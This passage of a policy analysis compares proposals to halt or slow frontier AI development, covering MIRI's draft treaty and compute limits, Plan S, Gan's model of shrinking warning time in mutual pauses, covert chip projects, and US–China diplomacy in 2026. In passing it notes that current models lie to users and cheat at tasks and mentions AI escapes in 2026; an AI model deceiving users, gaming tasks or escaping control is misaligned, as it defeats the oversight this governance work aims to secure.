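OpenAI published the GPT-3 figure. The Astra figure is a rough calculation based on Fithian's estimate that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for at least four months. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the rate MIRI's researchers use for an H100.

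Existing models would stay legal, but developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to improve one through further training. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public, so governments could not withdraw them. The Technical Body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars.

MIRI's researchers call these numbers best guesses. They set the limit below the 2025 frontier because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time a treaty took effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels and required navies to scrap ships.

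Another advantage of the low limit is that breaking it would not immediately produce a dangerous model. MIRI's researchers are unsure whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s. On their assumptions, such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need about 30 years to match Astra's training compute. Inspectors would have plenty of time to find it, provided training methods did not improve much.

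### Why MIRI prefers a halt to a slower pace

Because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody knows how much AI development would need to slow down. Developers don't write a model's goals, and researchers can't reliably read or edit the goals that emerge from training. Developers haven't managed to stop even current models from lying to users or cheating at tasks. MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, so they want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

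AI 2040 relies on expert-level AI systems to do much of the alignment research. MIRI's researchers object that early systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They accept that the approach might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. AI 2040 and MIRI disagree about whether an AI can be capable enough to help and still weak enough to control, and no experiment has settled the question.

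A limit set too late would also be very hard to correct. Before training a model, developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do. If the limit is too low, people lose some benefits until governments raise it, but if it is too high and somebody trains a dangerous model, governments must control how people use that model as well as how they train new ones. During the delay, the number of chips keeps growing and governments have more time to build secret data centres.

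In 2025 the draft took the view that it was not obvious existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. This has already become a problem, because AI systems now help to build their successors. A halt would also have to restrict how current models are used, and MIRI's researchers said in 2025 that it was unclear how hard it would be to monitor such use.

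### The alternatives MIRI rejects

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same MIRI team, recommends building an "Off Switch" first. This means the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it, much like Carlsmith's "brakes". The agenda rates the risks of this path and three others:

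| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-touch regulation** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a national project, the US government would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development worldwide. The idea draws on earlier writing by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. To succeed, the government would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war, solve alignment, turn its advantage into lasting control and stop anyone from seizing power at home. If, for illustration, each of these six steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the project would have about a one in four chance.

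Light-touch regulation leaves companies largely in charge. Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would accept this once AI could help create new weapons of mass destruction. They also doubt that better defences would be enough, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

In a threat-of-sabotage scenario, the United States and China would keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects. Each would need to see what the other was doing and be able to act in time. Barnett and Scher note that this might require so much mutual monitoring that the arrangement would resemble a global Off Switch.

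The ratings are the authors' own judgements. Their table also omits the strongest alternative to a halt, an agreed, gradual increase in capability like the one in AI 2040, which was published a year later. The table is therefore much better evidence for choosing a halt over a race than over a slowdown.

### Plan S

The AI Futures Project describes Plan S, its own version of a halt, as an alternative to its main plan. Frontier research would stop worldwide by 2030, but existing models and data centres would keep running. The United States and China would put auditors inside each other's AI projects and track every advanced chip. China would agree because it feared falling further behind in compute and was afraid of what an American superintelligence might do to it.

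Governments would also ban research on better algorithms, and the group hopes such research would become as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. It expects progress under Plan S to slow at least tenfold.

MIRI's researchers wrote their treaty to last as long as necessary, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade. The world might be better prepared by then, but it might also be at war or have a large stock of chips ready for a sudden race. If governments instead chose to resume AI development, they would first want to know how to build more powerful AI safely, and the AI Futures Project suspects that the next step would look much like its main plan.

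The AI Futures Project considers Plan S simpler than its main plan and harder to get wrong, but expects fierce opposition from AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that recent political momentum favoured Plan S and asked why campaigners did not use that momentum. Another replied that a deal against all AI progress could not last for millennia, so the world would eventually face the same choices again. That is surely true, but a halt only has to last until researchers solve alignment.

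### Thresholds that must keep falling

The limit of 10^24 FLOP would soon become too generous if training methods kept improving. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, about threefold a year in MIRI's draft, governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady:

limit after *t* years = 10^24 / 3^*t*

After two years the limit would be about 10^23 operations, and after a little over four it would be 10^22. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, and nobody would have to register a cluster that small. Eventually people could train models with that much computation on home computers. MIRI's researchers aren't sure governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

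Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. If a research ban reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 20 per cent, the limit would take about 25 years to fall to 10^22.

The Technical Body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed to keep it. MIRI's researchers like the Council's consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax, but it also makes them hard to tighten, since either the United States or China could refuse a reduction that would hurt its own companies.

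### Policing research

MIRI's researchers admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their draft would outlaw doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Enforcement would rely mainly on the interviews, auditors and whistleblowers that Scher describes elsewhere.

One cited precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. US courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

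AI research is harder to contain than nuclear weapons research, because many useful experiments need only a few chips and the knowledge is already widespread. It is also hard to define which research is prohibited. A better way to train a medical model might also improve a general-purpose one, and the Technical Body would have to decide whether the work was legal.

MIRI's researchers reply that they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. They expect most scientists to obey the law, so ending funding and publication would by itself achieve a lot. But they concede that the agreement might fail if somebody found a completely different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips. A research ban could make that discovery less likely, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice a small group working on it.

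### Force against outsiders

Any country with enough chips could undermine the halt, so the draft lets members act against countries that have not signed it. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. MIRI's researchers cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

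The draft's definitions make this power broader than it first appears, because they count unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The coalition could therefore regard a government as a lawful target for secretly training a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used.

The draft also requires force to be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping AI development. The attacker must explain publicly what would end the operation, and may not annex territory or change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards.

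That review would be weak if the attacker were the United States or China, since either could veto a finding against itself. A country outside the coalition would have made no promise not to retaliate, and might have nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers argue that countries may use force whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the rules openly and deter violations. That argument is reasonable for a small country with one large data centre, but much less reassuring if China or the United States breaks the agreement, because attacking either could start the kind of war that Barnett and Scher fear the threat of sabotage could cause.

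### A halt that never ends

The draft treaty has unlimited duration and contains no test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying discussion, MIRI's researchers suggest several possible conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
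- A single, globally monitored project is ready to continue with due caution.

Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Members would review the agreement every three years, but both the United States and China would have to approve any amendment. Either could therefore prolong the halt after the other was ready to end it, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

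Some critics fear that such a system would become a permanent tyranny, because it would monitor researchers and put the world's AI chips under government supervision. MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestrained race is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their research agenda still gives a halt a medium risk of a lasting bad regime, its worst rating in any category.

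A separate objection to a halt is the harm done by waiting. MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, but a risk of that size does not by itself justify decades of delay. If safety work reduces a 10 per cent risk by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an ideal delay of about five weeks for people alive today. Using Carlsmith's lower death rate raises it to five and a half years, and counting future generations as he does raises it to about 14 years. MIRI's case for a much longer halt depends on its belief that the danger is far above 10 per cent and that alignment research will be slow.

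## How long an agreement could last

A ten-year treaty may not last ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of its own agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within a decade at roughly 48 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and the agreement would hold for a little over seven of the promised ten years on average.

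The danger may grow, however, because companies keep adding compute while the agreement keeps capability fixed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models how this affects a pause between two rival countries.

### A leader that slows down alone

Gan begins without an agreement. The country that is behind advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which economists call diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it fades as the gap narrows:

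follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with 80 per cent of its progress coming from diffusion. If normal progress is 1 a month, *a* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13. When the leader stops, the follower draws level after:

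catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) = 7.5 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months

The leader can therefore stop for twice the length of its lead. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, so Gan estimates it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep part of its lead indefinitely, provided it still moves faster than the follower's own research. If it moves at speed *v*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. At half speed, that is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.13, or about 2.3 months. After a year the leader would still be three months ahead, whereas a rival that carried on at full speed would have drawn level. At a tenth of the normal pace, the leader is slower than the follower's own research, and the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

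A smaller lead also gives less protection against surprises. After that year at half speed, the leader could stop for only about eight months, instead of 12, without losing its lead. In Gan's full model, where compute keeps growing, a leader can stay ahead by putting just 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. It would then have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

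Slowing down late can increase the danger. In one simulation with no rival, a cap on monthly risk cuts the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival racing, the same cap raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the rival catches up just when both have their most dangerous systems. Making researchers use older models, a measure similar to Amodei's waiting period, raises the worldwide chance to 87 per cent. These results depend on assumed risks and on the assumption that the rival learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

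### How the warning time shrinks

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI, and the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that compute still doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A country that cheats can therefore do research twice as fast with each year of the pause.

Suppose two equal countries pause, and a secret project would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead if it began on the first day. Its speed at month *t* is 2^(*t*/12) times the initial speed. Adding up that speed over the first 12 months gives the total work required. A project that starts *d* months into the pause finishes when it has done the same amount of work, which takes:

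time needed = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

After a year, this is 12 × log₂ 1.5, or seven months. The table also shows how long a follower six months behind would need to reach the leader's frozen level. That time falls more slowly, because more compute does not speed up diffusion.

| Secret project begins | Time needed by an equal rival | Time needed by a follower |
|---|---|---|
| **At once** | 12 months | 12 months |
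| **After 1 year** | 7.0 months | 8.6 months |
| **After 2 years** | 3.9 months | 5.7 months |
| **After 5 years** | 0.5 months | 1.1 months |

Gan gives the follower's times for the first two years, and the last one comes from extending the same equations. The gap between the two countries' known models would look the same throughout the pause, so comparing them would not reveal that the warning time was running out.

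### When inspection costs too much

With less warning, inspectors must find a violation sooner. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A cheater caught in time gets 1, because the other country starts racing again. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so a chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter it.

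The chance of catching a project within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *m* is the average number of findings inspectors would make about it each month. A 32 per cent chance requires *m* × *w* to be about 0.383. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a country will accept a loss of no more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, which limits *m* to about 0.0556. The warning time, *w*, must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

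A follower's catch-up time falls below that level after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to the two countries. Other assumptions give different dates:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| **Gan's main example** | 18.9 |
| **The two countries are equal** | 12.4 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
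| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same verified safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Inspection costs half as much** | At least 31.8 |
| **Inspection costs twice as much** | Never worth starting |

Gan invented the payoffs and inspection costs, so none of these dates is a forecast. The result that warning time shrinks is more robust, because it holds whenever a cheater can use the growing stock of compute. However, in the game, being overtaken is a decisive loss, whereas in Gan's own simulation, a leader overtaken during a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced level first once the pause ends.

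In the model, a longer pause is much safer if the agreement holds and the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent after a one-year mutual pause and 7 per cent after two years. If the first country can't remove that danger, the chance after a two-year pause is 79 per cent.

### A five-year pause

AI 2040 would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Gan presents the clock as a test this pause would have to pass, and thinks passing it depends on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety work.

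The case of equal rivals matches AI 2040 most closely, because the plan would publish research and let other countries catch up. For the agreement to last five years with compute doubling every six months, inspection would have to cost less than a tenth of what Gan assumes. But figures that Forethought quotes from the plan's supplement imply that compute would by then double only about every 18 months. At that rate, by Gan's formula, the agreement would last a little over two and a half years at the assumed cost, or five years if inspection cost about 40 per cent less.

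That would be encouraging if a secret project still needed 12 months at the start of the pause. But the world's compute would have grown enormously before 2035, so a project might need only weeks or days. The reduction depends on how strongly compute affects research speed.

### What ten times less compute would do

Gan's square-root rule implies that ten times as much compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project expects a larger effect. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by automated AI research, by a factor of about six (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8).

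The estimate comes from a mathematical model. A company uses research compute for experiments, automated researchers and training its best models, and the group assumes an equal cut to all three. Progress is ten times slower at first, because training gets a tenth of the operations. It then partly recovers as researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. The easier such methods are to find, the more progress recovers, and if they were extremely hard to find, the slowdown would stay close to tenfold.

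The group ran the model with many combinations of inputs to get the range. Larsen says most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving today. Another important input, the effect of experimental compute on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The result remains an informed guess because no one has tested how losing nine-tenths of its chips would affect a company during an intelligence explosion.

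Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a different method and also find that AI progress depends strongly on compute. They study METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, and a model of how spending on compute also improves algorithms, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. But their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it can't confirm the sixfold figure for that case.

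### Davidson's dry tinder

Davidson's "dry tinder", the chips built during a slowdown, would make a race much faster if the slowdown failed. In his post for Forethought, he calculates that under AI 2040 the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

- By 2033, it would be 5², or 25, times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks.
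- By 2040, it would be 5⁴, or roughly 600, times as fast, and the same explosion would take less than a day.

The second figure is very uncertain. If the AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8 also applied to increases in compute, the explosion would take from about two and a half days to two hours. The relationship might also not hold over a 10,000-fold increase, because some experiments take time however many chips a company has. But even a speed-up far smaller than Davidson's would leave less than the seven months of warning that Gan's example requires.

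Software would add to the problem, because a country that broke the agreement could almost immediately use all the published methods that governments had banned as too dangerous.

Davidson thinks this makes the pause unstable, because each country has reason to strike first if it fears that another could reach superintelligence within a week. He also thinks that if the agreement collapses, the resulting race is faster and harder to control than the one the agreement prevented.

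How much this matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. If uncontrolled development were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, an agreement that removed the shortage and then failed could make the world much less safe. AI 2040 is therefore a better bet for people who already expect disaster than for those who think it unlikely.

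### Destroying chips or limiting them

AI 2040 proposes letting the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that either could detect a violation and act within days, but he worries most that a government would choose not to act. The plan requires each country to be willing to destroy its rival's chips, and fear of retaliation could stop it from doing so, just as that fear deters nuclear attacks.

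China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because under the plan it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. If both countries destroyed their new chips, each would be left with a protected reserve that matched its share before the deal, and China's would be a tenth the size of the American one. Davidson adds that they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could quickly rebuild. Responding to a suspected violation could therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy.

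Gan's model has a similar weakness. If leaders believe that racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, they would rather stay paused than restart when another party cheats, and a potential cheat knows this. Safety research makes the threat to restart believable only after about six months.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but would also remove the last chance to notice a false alarm.

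The other remedy is to stop building AI chips and the factories that make them, and let capability rise slowly through better software. In the clock model, a secret project started in the fifth year would then take as long as one started on the first day, provided both used the same methods. Nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether to severely damage the economy. A hardwired pause would go further by replacing chips that can train models with chips that can only run them.

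But methods would change under Davidson's version. He accepts that software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. Companies with plenty of compute can also use safer designs, such as large models that reason in readable text. With less compute, they might need smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards letting software advance first while limiting chips, because that is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if better software proves too hard to make safe. They would find it much harder to demolish valuable data centres after discovering that they couldn't monitor them. This is a strong argument for limiting chips at first, despite the lost growth.

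### Covert projects

Both remedies could still fail if inspectors missed some chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in very large data centres, and suppliers' records would help trace the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, report that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly.

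In one branch of AI 2040, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of 200 million worldwide. A leading company using 50 million for research would have a hundred times as much compute. If each tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold, the covert project would need about 36 years to do what the company does in one, with a range of roughly 12 to 64 years.

The gap would be smaller if the project could use other people's discoveries. One of AI 2040's authors estimates that about 38 per cent of progress would leak to covert projects if companies published their research, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy. He also estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the other parties, or comes close enough to force them to act, and considers a breakdown of the agreement more likely. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions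 about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

These estimates concern a small hidden stock of chips, whereas a cheater in Gan's model can draw on its country's growing research capacity. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a project limited to the old, missing ones would not speed up as national compute grew. But the inspectors' task would become harder as the number of chips increased. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips, they must account for 99.75 per cent of the total if there are 200 million chips, and 99.9975 per cent if there are 20 billion.

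### How an agreement should end

Even if countries comply with an agreement, it can last too long or end too soon. Finke argues that governments must agree on why they are limiting AI before they can decide when to lift the limits. A country worried about uncontrollable AI might want to resume development after a breakthrough in alignment, while one worried about unemployment would see no reason to.

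The evidence needed to end an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one that would last until development can proceed without extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse, so progress on alignment alone would not be enough to end it. An agreement meant only to give governments time to prepare could have a fixed end date. One meant to stop the race itself might reasonably end once countries had created a joint project.

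Finke distinguishes conditions for raising a limit from conditions for ending the agreement altogether, and compares several options:

| Condition | How well it reflects the danger | How easy it is to verify | Freedom it leaves governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed date** | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium |
| **A global AI project exists** | Medium | High | Low |
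| **Enough progress on safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Extraordinary events justify withdrawal** | Low | Low | High |

Finke gives most weight to whether the condition for ending an agreement reflects the danger, but the condition that does this best is hard to define. A council of experts could judge whether AI was safe enough, though governments might not accept its view of which risks matter. A lack of incidents is easier to check, but it provides little evidence about the safety of more powerful systems that nobody has built. Someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could also cause an incident.

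Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for deciding that the agreement had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, and governments still dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 2003 was valid.

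Finke recommends a five-year agreement with limits in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The short notice is meant to stop a country outside the agreement from overtaking those inside it.

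A known end date is risky because companies can spend the final years of the limits preparing to race. If they prepare by buying chips, they add to what Davidson calls "dry tinder", so a fixed term works better alongside a limit on compute. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart.

A notice period for withdrawal may not be enough to protect the other parties. In Gan's example, an equal rival could gain a decisive lead in 3.9 months after a two-year pause. A government could announce its withdrawal and illegally start work the same day, so its partners would need the right to respond as soon as they found the breach.

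## Whether governments would agree

Every proposal except voluntary restraint by companies needs at least one government to act, and the more ambitious ones need both the United States and China. At the end of 2026, neither country was offering to slow its own developers. Both said people must stay in control of AI, and they had begun official talks about its risks.

### The White House

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so his remark covered more than systems that outperform the best humans. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad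 elements and that "we have to watch it".

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required developers to share safety test results. That December, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House accord he signed with six companies in September 2026 does not limit the speed of development.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, opposes slowing down for a different reason, arguing that American laboratories' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he had said the United States could not pause because China would not.

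A Chinese pause that American inspectors could verify would largely answer Bessent's objection, but it would do little to answer Trump's, because he objects to limits on AI as such. Better inspection technology will therefore make little difference in Washington until Trump changes his view of the danger or leaves office. *AI 2040* dates its deal to 2029, when his successor will be in the White House.

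### Congress and company money

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the president. The Casar and Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

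Three legislators are far from a majority, and a recorded vote is better evidence of what Congress as a whole would accept. The clearest one came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But the vote protected the states' existing powers, and a senator could support that without wanting to slow any company down.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, which in practice means many from each party. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. A ten-year agreement on AI would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

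Companies are funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

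This spending is mostly about domestic rules, so we can infer little from it about how hard companies would fight a treaty. It does show that a company's public statements are a poor predictor of its lobbying. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement on pacing without giving anything up. Support for a particular bill that would delay its own next model would be much stronger evidence that it is willing to slow down.

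### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have told pollsters for several years that they would like AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Three surveys asked about this in different ways.

| Survey | Sample and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YouGov for the AI Policy Institute** | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | Slow down the development of AI, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
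| **Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project** | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| **Future of Life Institute** | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

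The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter regulation, which is a reason to read their questions carefully. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent, for instance, combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. But Gallup's partner is mainly concerned with keeping America ahead of its rivals, and its result was just as lopsided, so the wish for a more cautious pace is probably real.

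These polls don't show whether people would support a treaty, because none of the questions covered an agreement with China, Chinese inspectors in American data centres or what the United States should do if China carried on. In the Gallup survey, about four in five people also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone who holds both views might welcome a verified agreement, or might want to slow down only while America stays ahead.

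All three surveys also predate the escapes, attacks and company pauses of 2026, so concern may have grown since. None shows how many people would change their vote over AI, which matters more to a politician than their survey answers. The surveys suggest that an American president who wanted a slowdown could find public support for it, but they give much less reason to expect voters to push a reluctant president into one.

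### What China has said and done

Chinese leaders readily talk about AI safety but have not offered to slow down. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That goal is close to what advocates of a slowdown want, but Xi did not say how much delay he would accept to achieve it.

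In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with US-China talks alongside it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, to coordinate rules between countries and help developing ones gain access to AI. Governments could in principle use such a body to agree on limits, but China presented it as a way to spread AI more widely.

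The Chinese government is pushing people and businesses to adopt AI quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Most slowdown proposals would leave existing models in use, so this push is less of an obstacle than it seems. China also has the legal means to hold companies back. Since 2023 it has required developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, and officials could make that assessment stricter.

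The dispute over chips makes China more suspicious of American motives. On 4 December, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused countries that abuse export controls of creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The United States had just stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, a restriction that has reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models.

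Chinese developers are responding by using Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent believes China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right, foreign suppliers will keep their leverage for some time. But as China makes more of its own chips, inspectors will learn less from Nvidia's sales records and depend more on access to Chinese factories. Those records already have gaps. Jensen Huang told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

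Anews also reports that Beijing has proposed export controls of its own, on Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking and were trained on sensitive data. The government may think these tools are too dangerous to spread, or it may want to keep a valuable technology to itself. Only the first motive would make it a likely partner in a slowdown.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue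 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other directly of serious incidents. None of this would slow AI down. Shared tests would still help anyone who later wanted a capability ceiling, because the two countries would need to measure capability in the same way.

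The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen produced one result. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. But VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general and set no limits on military systems.

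Trump and Xi's promise is unwritten, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that a commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding mainly extends the earlier one.

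UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the Chinese and US governments had confirmed a separate meeting of officials for 27 November. Three days before the planned meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. It remains unclear whether the officials met on the 27th or agreed on anything.

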